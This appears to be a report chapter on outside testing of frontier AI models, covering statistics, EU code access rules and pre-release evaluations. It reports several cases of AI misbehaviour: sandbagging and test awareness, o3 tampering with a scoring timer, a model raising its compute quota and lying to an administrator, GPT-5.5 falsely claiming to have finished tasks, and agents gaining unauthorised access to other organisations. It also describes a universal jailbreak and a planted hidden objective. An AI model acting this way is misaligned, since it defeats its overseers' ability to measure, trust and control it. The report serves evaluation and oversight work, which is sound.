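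For large tests, evaluators use other AI models to grade answers and scan transcripts. The network wants evaluators to check a representative sample of this work against human judgement and to keep the grading model's records as well as those of the agent being tested.

A model that realises it is being tested may deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. This makes its good behaviour weaker evidence that it wouldn't sandbag when it doesn't suspect such a test. Even an absence of these signs wouldn't show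 that a model was unaware of the test, because it can recognise a test without writing that it has.

### How many runs are enough

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators need repeated runs and should report their uncertainty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs. An approximate 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

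where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of independent runs.

| Runs | Successes | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | ±30 points | 30% to 90% |
| 40 | 24 | ±15 points | 45% to 75% |
| 160 | 96 | ±8 points | 52% to 68% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. (The formula is crude with only ten runs, and the better Wilson interval gives 31% to 83%.) Forty runs are often too few to compare two models. If a second model succeeded in 30 of 40 runs, or 75%, the interval for the difference between the two would range from about 5 points in favour of the first model to 35 points in favour of the second.

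In tests for dangerous abilities, the most reassuring result is no successes at all, but small samples make that result especially misleading. An agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 straight failures. Even a low success rate may matter if attempts are cheap. An attacker whose agent succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, and at $50 a try would pay $1,000 per success on average. OpenAI recommends considering the cost per success as well as the success rate when reporting results.

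Evaluators need enough different tasks as well as enough runs, because repeating the same few tasks reduces the margin of error less than the formula suggests. If an agent attempts ten tasks 16 times each, always succeeding at six and always failing at four, the formula gives a margin of 8 points for the 160 runs. But the test provides only ten independent observations about similar tasks in general, so the margin for those tasks is closer to 30 points.

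Meeting one of these demands can leave too little money or too few questions to meet another. An evaluator with 200 questions who follows the network's split and keeps 20% for the final score has only 40 for that score, which brings the margin back to 15 points. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 160 runs of an agent could use 16 billion tokens. The network doesn't say what an evaluator with few resources should give up first. Evaluators can at least report the margin, so that readers don't mistake a ten-run result for a firm finding.

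### How much should evaluators publish?

Publishing everything about a test lets others repeat it and find mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating tests often reveals errors in the original code, biased scoring, or results that vary with slight changes in wording. A flawed test that an evaluator keeps private may produce wrong results for years.

But published questions can end up in a later model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. Some material is also dangerous to publish. Questions about the hardest steps in making a pathogen reveal which steps those are, and a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows readers how to repeat it.

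Even advocates of openness accept some limits. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximising transparency by default, with enough information for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian position also includes "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as hazardous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. The disagreement is over how much falls under the exceptions and who decides.

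SecureBio keeps some of its tasks to itself and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on tasks it has shared. A much better score on the shared tasks would suggest that those tasks had leaked. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to help trace leaks, and gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks. These are good defences against contamination, but outsiders have to trust SecureBio that the hidden tasks are sound, unless a second evaluator gets access to them and checks.

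Developers can also learn the questions during the test, because evaluators usually send their prompts to a model on the developer's computers. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' material poorly. The newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that technical remedies have shown little so far. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and substituted five rows of a public dataset for a confidential biology test. A later collaboration with Google DeepMind used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but published only the method, not a score.

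Commercial secrets raise a different problem, because the company being assessed is the one that wants secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November report removed information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have helped choose between them, but they never saw the evidence.

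Evaluators can publish much of what a reader needs without revealing anything hazardous or especially secret. This includes the claim under test, the harness, the budget, the number of tasks and runs, and how many successes they threw out and why. For example, METR could report how far cheating had inflated its GPT-5.4 estimate without publishing any of the tasks.

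## The European Code of Practice and the access a sound test needs

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Unlike AEF-1 and the other published rules, it is backed by a binding law, so a developer that declines to sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The code's safety and security chapter covers when developers must bring in outside evaluators and what they must give them.

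Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers must always assess four such risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

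In April 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

### When a developer must bring in outsiders

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders test a model. These tests are part of the full risk assessment they must complete before putting the model on the EU market. The requirement for outside testing has two exceptions.

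A developer can skip outside tests for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially add to the risk. A company's most capable new model would seldom qualify, but a smaller and cheaper one might. The older model must have either been through the full assessment or gone on sale before the code appeared, and in the second case outsiders may never have tested it.

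The other exception is for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The fewer qualified evaluators there are, the easier this exception is to use.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. That wording is stricter than AEF-1's, which bars only control by the developer, but it doesn't specify whether earning fees from a developer counts as dependence. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, is working on an answer. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications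 and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts suggested criteria for financial and management independence, and the office's views may still change.

Developers must use outside evaluators only when they release a model. They must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, but they can run these themselves. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any outside evaluator had to see it.

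After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. Developers still choose the evaluators, although they must publish their selection criteria.

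Outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office along with the developer's own report on the model, as far as confidentiality allows. The developer must describe what access it gave, or have the evaluators describe it to the office directly. The public may get much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary of their report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

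### What counts as adequate access

Samwald and colleagues say outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the developer's own testers. Besides the chain of thought and a version of the model with few safeguards, these can include the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token), activations (the numbers it computes internally) and gradients (how small changes to the model would affect its output). Evaluators should also get relevant training data and past test results, enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineering help with bugs.

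Most of this list applies only "as appropriate". Under the code's glossary, a measure can be appropriate because it is best practice, state of the art, or beyond the state of the art. Best practice means whatever developers of such models accept as the best available method. The lowest of these standards therefore depends on the companies that have to meet it, and if they all gave evaluators little access, a developer could defend that as normal.

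The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, though not as a fixed minimum. Practice in 2025 fell well short of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

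A longer test has a drawback besides delay. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators who start 20 business days ahead may test a version quite different from the product.

### How shallow access misleads an evaluator

An evaluation produces a false negative when it misses a dangerous ability. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers are prone to false negatives because they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. They can also mistake a refusal for inability, unless they have a version of the model that doesn't refuse or at least know the developer's standing instructions to the model.

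Even an evaluator who has found the right prompt may miss a rare answer. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model will write exactly that answer:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first token and each later p is the probability of the next token given the ones before it. Suppose a dangerous answer is five tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.16. The model will then write it about once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sampled 300 answers would have only a 3% chance of seeing it.

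Some developers could let evaluators see log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of these numbers. The evaluator could then calculate the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues cite such direct estimates as one benefit of access beyond prompts and outputs. However, an estimate covers only the wordings the evaluator has thought of, and a model can express the same dangerous idea in many ways.

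Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on the evaluator's own examples, can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. This helps evaluators better estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, especially if customers can fine-tune the model too.

A false positive is the opposite mistake, in which the evaluator overestimates the danger. For example, an evaluator who can't search the training data may not notice that it contained the test questions. Evaluators who test a model without its filters may also overstate the danger of the finished product if they don't know how well the filters work. So developers have a reason of their own to give evaluators more time and information.

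### Three proposed Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They propose three Access Levels, which they believe match the three standards of appropriateness in the European code. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, the Access Levels grade only what an evaluator receives.

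| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the code | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, which may include the chain of thought and a version that doesn't refuse | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, a limited view of activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as the methods of internal tests and the measured performance of filters | State of the art | Models with significantly greater abilities |
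| AL3 | White-box: full power to inspect and change activations, and freer fine-tuning | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and controlled searches of training data | More innovative | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The match with the code is the paper's own interpretation, which the AI Office doesn't have to accept. Under this interpretation, the expected level of access can also rise over time. If most developers began to offer log-probabilities, AL2 access would become best practice, and a signatory would find it harder to defend offering only AL1.

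The terms "black-box" and "white-box" can mislead because authors define them differently. Charnock and colleagues, unlike Brundage and colleagues, count the chain of thought as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes training data and development documents in white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues class these materials separately as information. A published evaluation therefore needs to describe the access evaluators had as well as label it.

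### Four teams and one hidden objective

Most of the evidence for deeper access comes from experiments on particular techniques. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct comparison by Anthropic researchers, in which teams with different access investigated the same model.

The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, regardless of what the user wanted.

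Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they searched the training data, tried to elicit signs of the objective from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts through an interface and did not find the objective.

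The result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to establish it. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that a single failure would fall on the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. And because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, comparing the teams' results can't separate the value of the two.

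The experiment shows that skilled people with deep access can find a planted objective in three days. That is far less than the code's 20, so better access might partly make up for having less time. A real evaluator has a harder job, because there may be nothing to find. No team received a normal model, so nobody knows how often the same methods would lead a team to report an objective that wasn't there. A larger experiment could assign access at random and mix normal models in with the altered ones.

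### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, makes a more specific case for this access, based on models' awareness of being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, more prompts of the same kind won't correct the error. The problem matters most in tests for deception and other behaviour that could lead to a loss of control.

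Evaluators can already look for signs of such awareness in the chain of thought, as Apollo did with GPT-5.5. But to learn whether that awareness changes what a model does, they need to alter it. Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3 by editing its reasoning partway through a task. Removing the passages in which the model wondered whether it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Recognising a test made the model behave better, although it still misbehaved in many of the tests it recognised. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because editing a model's reasoning could also disturb it in other ways.

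Anthropic has also examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview for awareness that the model doesn't put into words. It found signs of this in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its awareness in only 0.8%. In separate work, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into words and found such signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

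Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that a model's awareness of being tested is always present and always affects the result of a black-box test. This is a sensible precaution because an evaluator limited to outputs can't rule it out, but it goes further than the figures, which show unspoken awareness in a minority of cases. The tools for reading a model's internals can also be wrong, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's readings without the access Apollo is asking for.

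At a minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the model's raw chain of thought and activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has its own way of making a model less aware that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to use it or something equivalent. They should also get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

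Apollo specialises in tests for deception, so these demands would probably help its own work. But they are more modest than "white-box" suggests, since most need only black-box or grey-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Only the ability to change a model's internal state is clearly white-box, and Apollo asks for that mainly where the developer already uses it. A rule of equal access would also be easier to apply than a fixed list, because the AI Office could compare what the two groups of testers had.

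### The security case for limits

Giving an evaluator deep access creates another way for a company's secrets to leak. Hurel and colleagues studied this risk for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, through three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts in all. Participants came from AI developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. Google, which funded the project, has an interest as a developer in how much outsiders may see, though the paper is meant to make access easier to grant safely.

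The paper sorts the risks into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Any of these could help someone turn the model into a weapon. The paper gives each risk an indicative severity rating for each of six types of access, which range from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure.

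Charnock and colleagues explain that some of the dangers come directly from the access that makes tests better. The table below pairs these dangers with possible protections.

| What evaluators get | What it helps them find | What could go wrong | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version that doesn't refuse | Abilities hidden by refusals | Someone uses it to plan a cyberattack | Accounts that expire, with a record of every action |
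| Log-probabilities | Rare answers | Someone works out the model's size and design | Access only to the figures the test needs |
| Fine-tuning | Suppressed abilities | The training examples and bypass methods leak | Secure storage and strict limits on who can see them |
| Activations and gradients | Unspoken awareness of a test | Someone reconstructs part of the model | An interface or on-site work that keeps the weights with the developer |
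| Training data and internal reports | Gaps in the developer's own tests | Competitors copy the methods | A document room at the company and confidentiality agreements |

These protections rely on ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires and planning for the possibility that an attacker is already inside. Hurel and colleagues assign each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. The code similarly requires evaluators to have proper security procedures and developers to run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased model weights.

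Developers can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the model, for example by letting them request activations through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues think the risks of deeper access can probably be managed with methods already common in other industries, but someone has to build the interfaces and supervise the evaluators. A small developer may not have the staff, and even a large one may have to take engineers off other work shortly before a launch.

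The 2026 accidents at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute give some reason for caution about deeper access. Nobody has reported that these evaluators leaked a developer's secrets, but the accidents showed that respected testers can make serious mistakes. An agent with fewer safeguards could do more harm if it escaped a test. That risk is a good reason to require closed test environments before granting deeper access, but it doesn't justify withholding log-probabilities from an evaluator who isn't running an agent.

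### Enforcement in late 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, far fewer than the UK AI Security Institute employs.

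On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wanted details on cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

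In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the AI Office had sent requests on subjects including "external evaluation", according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed over whether the Act covers such incidents.

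*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that formal investigations could open that month.

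Some critics doubt that documents are enough. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena objects that developers also decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. The code partly answers this objection by requiring signatories to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. But these explanations are mostly not public, so outside researchers can't challenge them.

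The AI Office is also considering whether evaluators should work inside companies, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams there. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The proposed topics include access to models that a company uses only internally, how to settle disputes over the scope of an assessment, and the grounds on which a developer may redact a report.

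## Tests of finished models shortly before release

In the most common kind of outside evaluation, the evaluator gets a near-final version of a developer's model, usually through an interface like the one customers use, and tests it for days or weeks. The developer publishes a summary of the results in its system card on release day. Companies arranged such tests voluntarily well before the European code asked its signatories to.

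OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work they do. Some run independent evaluations with their own methods. Others review the developer's methods. To estimate what a malicious user could do with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained copies to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside testers to criticise it, changed it in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. The third group are subject experts, who try models on problems from their own field. One panel worked through biological scenarios with a version of GPT-5 that never refuses, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

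### What METR learned from o3 in 15 days

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in April 2025. METR had tested earlier versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini over 15 days. OpenAI also gave METR a subset of its own test results and some background for interpreting METR's results. According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. That was better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

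The model also tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR gave successful cheating a score of zero, so the cheating didn't inflate the estimate. Cheating was still a problem in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported it in all of its tests of cyber abilities.

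A model that cheats to raise its score might also underperform on purpose. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but cautioned that the outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's reasoning. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but added that tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances and that testing during development might also be important.

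Two other evaluators looked at different risks. Apollo Research gave one of the models 100 credits of computing time, too few for its job, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and then lied about it to an administrator. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. The British and American government institutes also had early access for testing, but OpenAI included none of their results in the system card's section on outside assessors.

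METR soon got some of the access it had wanted. When it tested GPT-5 that summer, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in its results. METR presumably had to take many of those answers on trust.

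### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards nobody could verify

At least five outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The table draws on the summaries that OpenAI published in the system card.

| Evaluator | Subject | Finding | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Beat all expert scores on tests of knowledge | Many refusals in the agent tests; no systematic attempt to get past the safeguards |
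| CAISI | Biology and cyberattacks | No sign of a broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security | The only comparison is with a version of GPT-5 that doesn't refuse |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, against 5 for GPT-5.4 | Weak at some skills that real attacks need, such as avoiding exposure |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks and safeguards | Completed a 32-step simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts | The simulated network had no active defences |
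| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4 | The model often suspected a test |

SecureBio had eight days, from 2 to 9 April, to test the model. It tested two versions that differed slightly from the one released to customers, and planned to repeat the tests on the released version.

Some of the figures rest on small samples. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the UK institute's expert-level cyber tasks at least once in five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4. These percentages and their margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, which would mean the models differed by four tasks, and that could be chance. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That success is still important because it shows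 that GPT-5.5 can complete an attack that GPT-5.4 never had and that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

A model's failure on a test can also be hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that the model got stuck on the earlier steps, which involved an ordinary computer network, so the test showed little about whether it could attack the control system itself.

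The public argument was about the refusals, filters and vetting that OpenAI was relying on to keep most customers from using the model's hacking skills. In six hours, the UK institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak, which got around these safeguards for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

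In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the general public, but Hashim noted that nothing would have stopped it from releasing Mythos as OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Developers are not obliged to listen to the evaluators they invite. Hashim accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust, but objected to leaving the decision to "a private company grading its own homework".

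Besides running its own tests, OpenAI had hired or invited other outside experts to attack the safeguards. The final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the known weaknesses, but weaker evidence about new ones, and the institute had just found one in less than a working day. Giving the institute a correctly configured version and a few more days would have dealt with this part of the criticism, but a company would still be free to ignore the result.

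### The tests of autumn 2026

A developer can also decline a test altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Financial Times sources cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute, which had worked with Anthropic before.

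METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, half the time the European code gives as an example, and could read the model's visible reasoning. It relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and trends from earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. The result was closer to a review of the developer's evidence than to an independent measurement, and an error in Anthropic's scores could have carried over into METR's conclusion.

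Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 together with Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. The system card of 9 November includes observations about an early version that METR (2026) had made by 23 September. METR considered this version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. As with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. METR finished a deeper assessment at the company in October, before the card appeared, and referred readers to that instead.

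SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a better example of what a short test can achieve. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It tested several configurations, including one with no biological safeguards and one with the full set that customers would get. In another, OpenAI had switched off the separate software filters, leaving the model's own training as the main protection. This version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening (presumably the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders), whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused more often under the same conditions.

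SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The evaluators received new release candidates on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The configurations with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered only if someone had got past the filters. Still, SecureBio checked OpenAI's fix before release, whereas GPT-5.5 was released without the evaluator having checked the fix. SecureBio published an account on 2 December, with a full technical report on its methods, results and limitations.

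More results on GPT-6.2 Astra arrived after the launch. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that the model had passed every test in the UK institute's hardest simulation, an attack on a well-defended corporate network. In April, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in only one in ten attempts on an undefended network.

Evaluation awareness limits all of these tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a figure in the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. METR accessed Mythos 5.2 through an ordinary programming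 interface, which would not have let it take such readings itself.

### What government institutes add

Like other evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, depend on developers' consent to test models. The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model before release, and CAISI began without a statute establishing it.

Government institutes rely on agreements rather than legal powers to get access to models. In August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. The British and American institutes can also share access to models and exchange staff under their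 2024 agreement on joint testing. They published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Government evaluators can work with people who know state secrets. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and other parts of the US government examined whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. But secrecy limits what the public learns from such work. In the system card, OpenAI reports only that the tests did not indicate a broad increase over a version of GPT-5 that doesn't refuse. Readers can't judge the danger of GPT-5.5 from this comparison unless they know how dangerous that version was.

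CAISI has also looked for ordinary security flaws. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. These findings are easier to use than an estimate of a model's abilities, because a company can fix a specific flaw and the tester can retry the attack.

The British institute has published findings that a developer would probably not want made public. On 28 September 2026, for example, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The report appeared 25 days after the model's system card, too late to warn the first customers.

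The institute has not always published so readily. Its blog lists no reports between December 2024 and November 2025 on tests of a particular company's new model, although the institute had early access to o3 in that period. Since CAISI stopped publishing its research, the public has learned of its findings mainly through the developers, if at all.

### How much the public learns

Contracts partly explain why evaluators publish little about these tests. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, but the excerpts do not limit its reasons for refusing approval to those two. One excerpt exempts academic and non-commercial publications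 based on the public version of a model. An evaluator with such a contract could therefore repeat its tests after release and publish the results without approval, but it could use only the access that ordinary customers have.

Another rough measure is how much space outside tests get in system cards. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 21 pages on OpenAI's own tests and two on tests by the UK institute and Apollo. The chapter on monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning, has about 27 pages on OpenAI's own tests and one on outside tests. The outside tests may have been thorough, but readers have little way to judge that from a short summary.

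*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published after release, looking for evidence on matters such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. However, they could not fill gaps in information about training data, content moderators or the resources used in training, because only the developers have that information.

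*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December, scored companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the 2025 index also changed some of the criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't reflect changes in behaviour alone. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The index covers far more than outside testing, but the low average suggests that companies usually publish little other information that could put evaluators' work in context.

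Outside tests before release also concentrate on a few risks. For o3 and GPT-5.5, the outside evaluators in OpenAI's system cards looked mainly at biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and deception. OpenAI tested for social bias itself. For GPT-5.5, it used more than 600 prompts, compared the replies to users with typically male and female names, and had an older model, GPT-4o, grade the differences. The four tests in the GPT-5.5 card of whether the model could speed up AI research were also OpenAI's own. Although it would be reasonable for outsiders to give priority to risks that could kill many people, bias affects far more users every day, and testing for it requires no secret information.

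### Does a test of the finished model come too late?

The main objection to pre-release testing is that some harm can happen earlier. A developer's staff often use a model before customers do. METR tested a version of Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before its launch, so Anthropic had a working version for at least that long. During such a period, a model could make mistakes in important code, sabotage research or help a malicious employee. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and a test scheduled just before a product launch could not have prevented the break-in.

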